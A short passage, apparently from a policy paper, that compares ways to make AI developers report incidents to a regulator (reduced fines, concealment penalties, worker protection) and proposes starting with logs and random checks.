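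| Reduced fines for prompt reports | Studies of the EPA's policy found more disclosure after enforcement, mostly of minor violations | That it would bring in serious AI incidents |
| Severe penalty for concealment | Mainly theory | The 3% maximum, and how developers would respond to it |
| Protection for all workers | Studies of corporate fraud show that employees expose many cases, and more where rewards exist | That protection without a reward would be enough |

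The regulator could introduce the parts in stages. It would make sense to start with the logs and random checks, because they would show how often developers now fail to report incidents. If the checks found almost no unreported incidents, the state would have little reason to impose a $150 million penalty. If they found serious ones, legislators would have better grounds for a large penalty than they do now.
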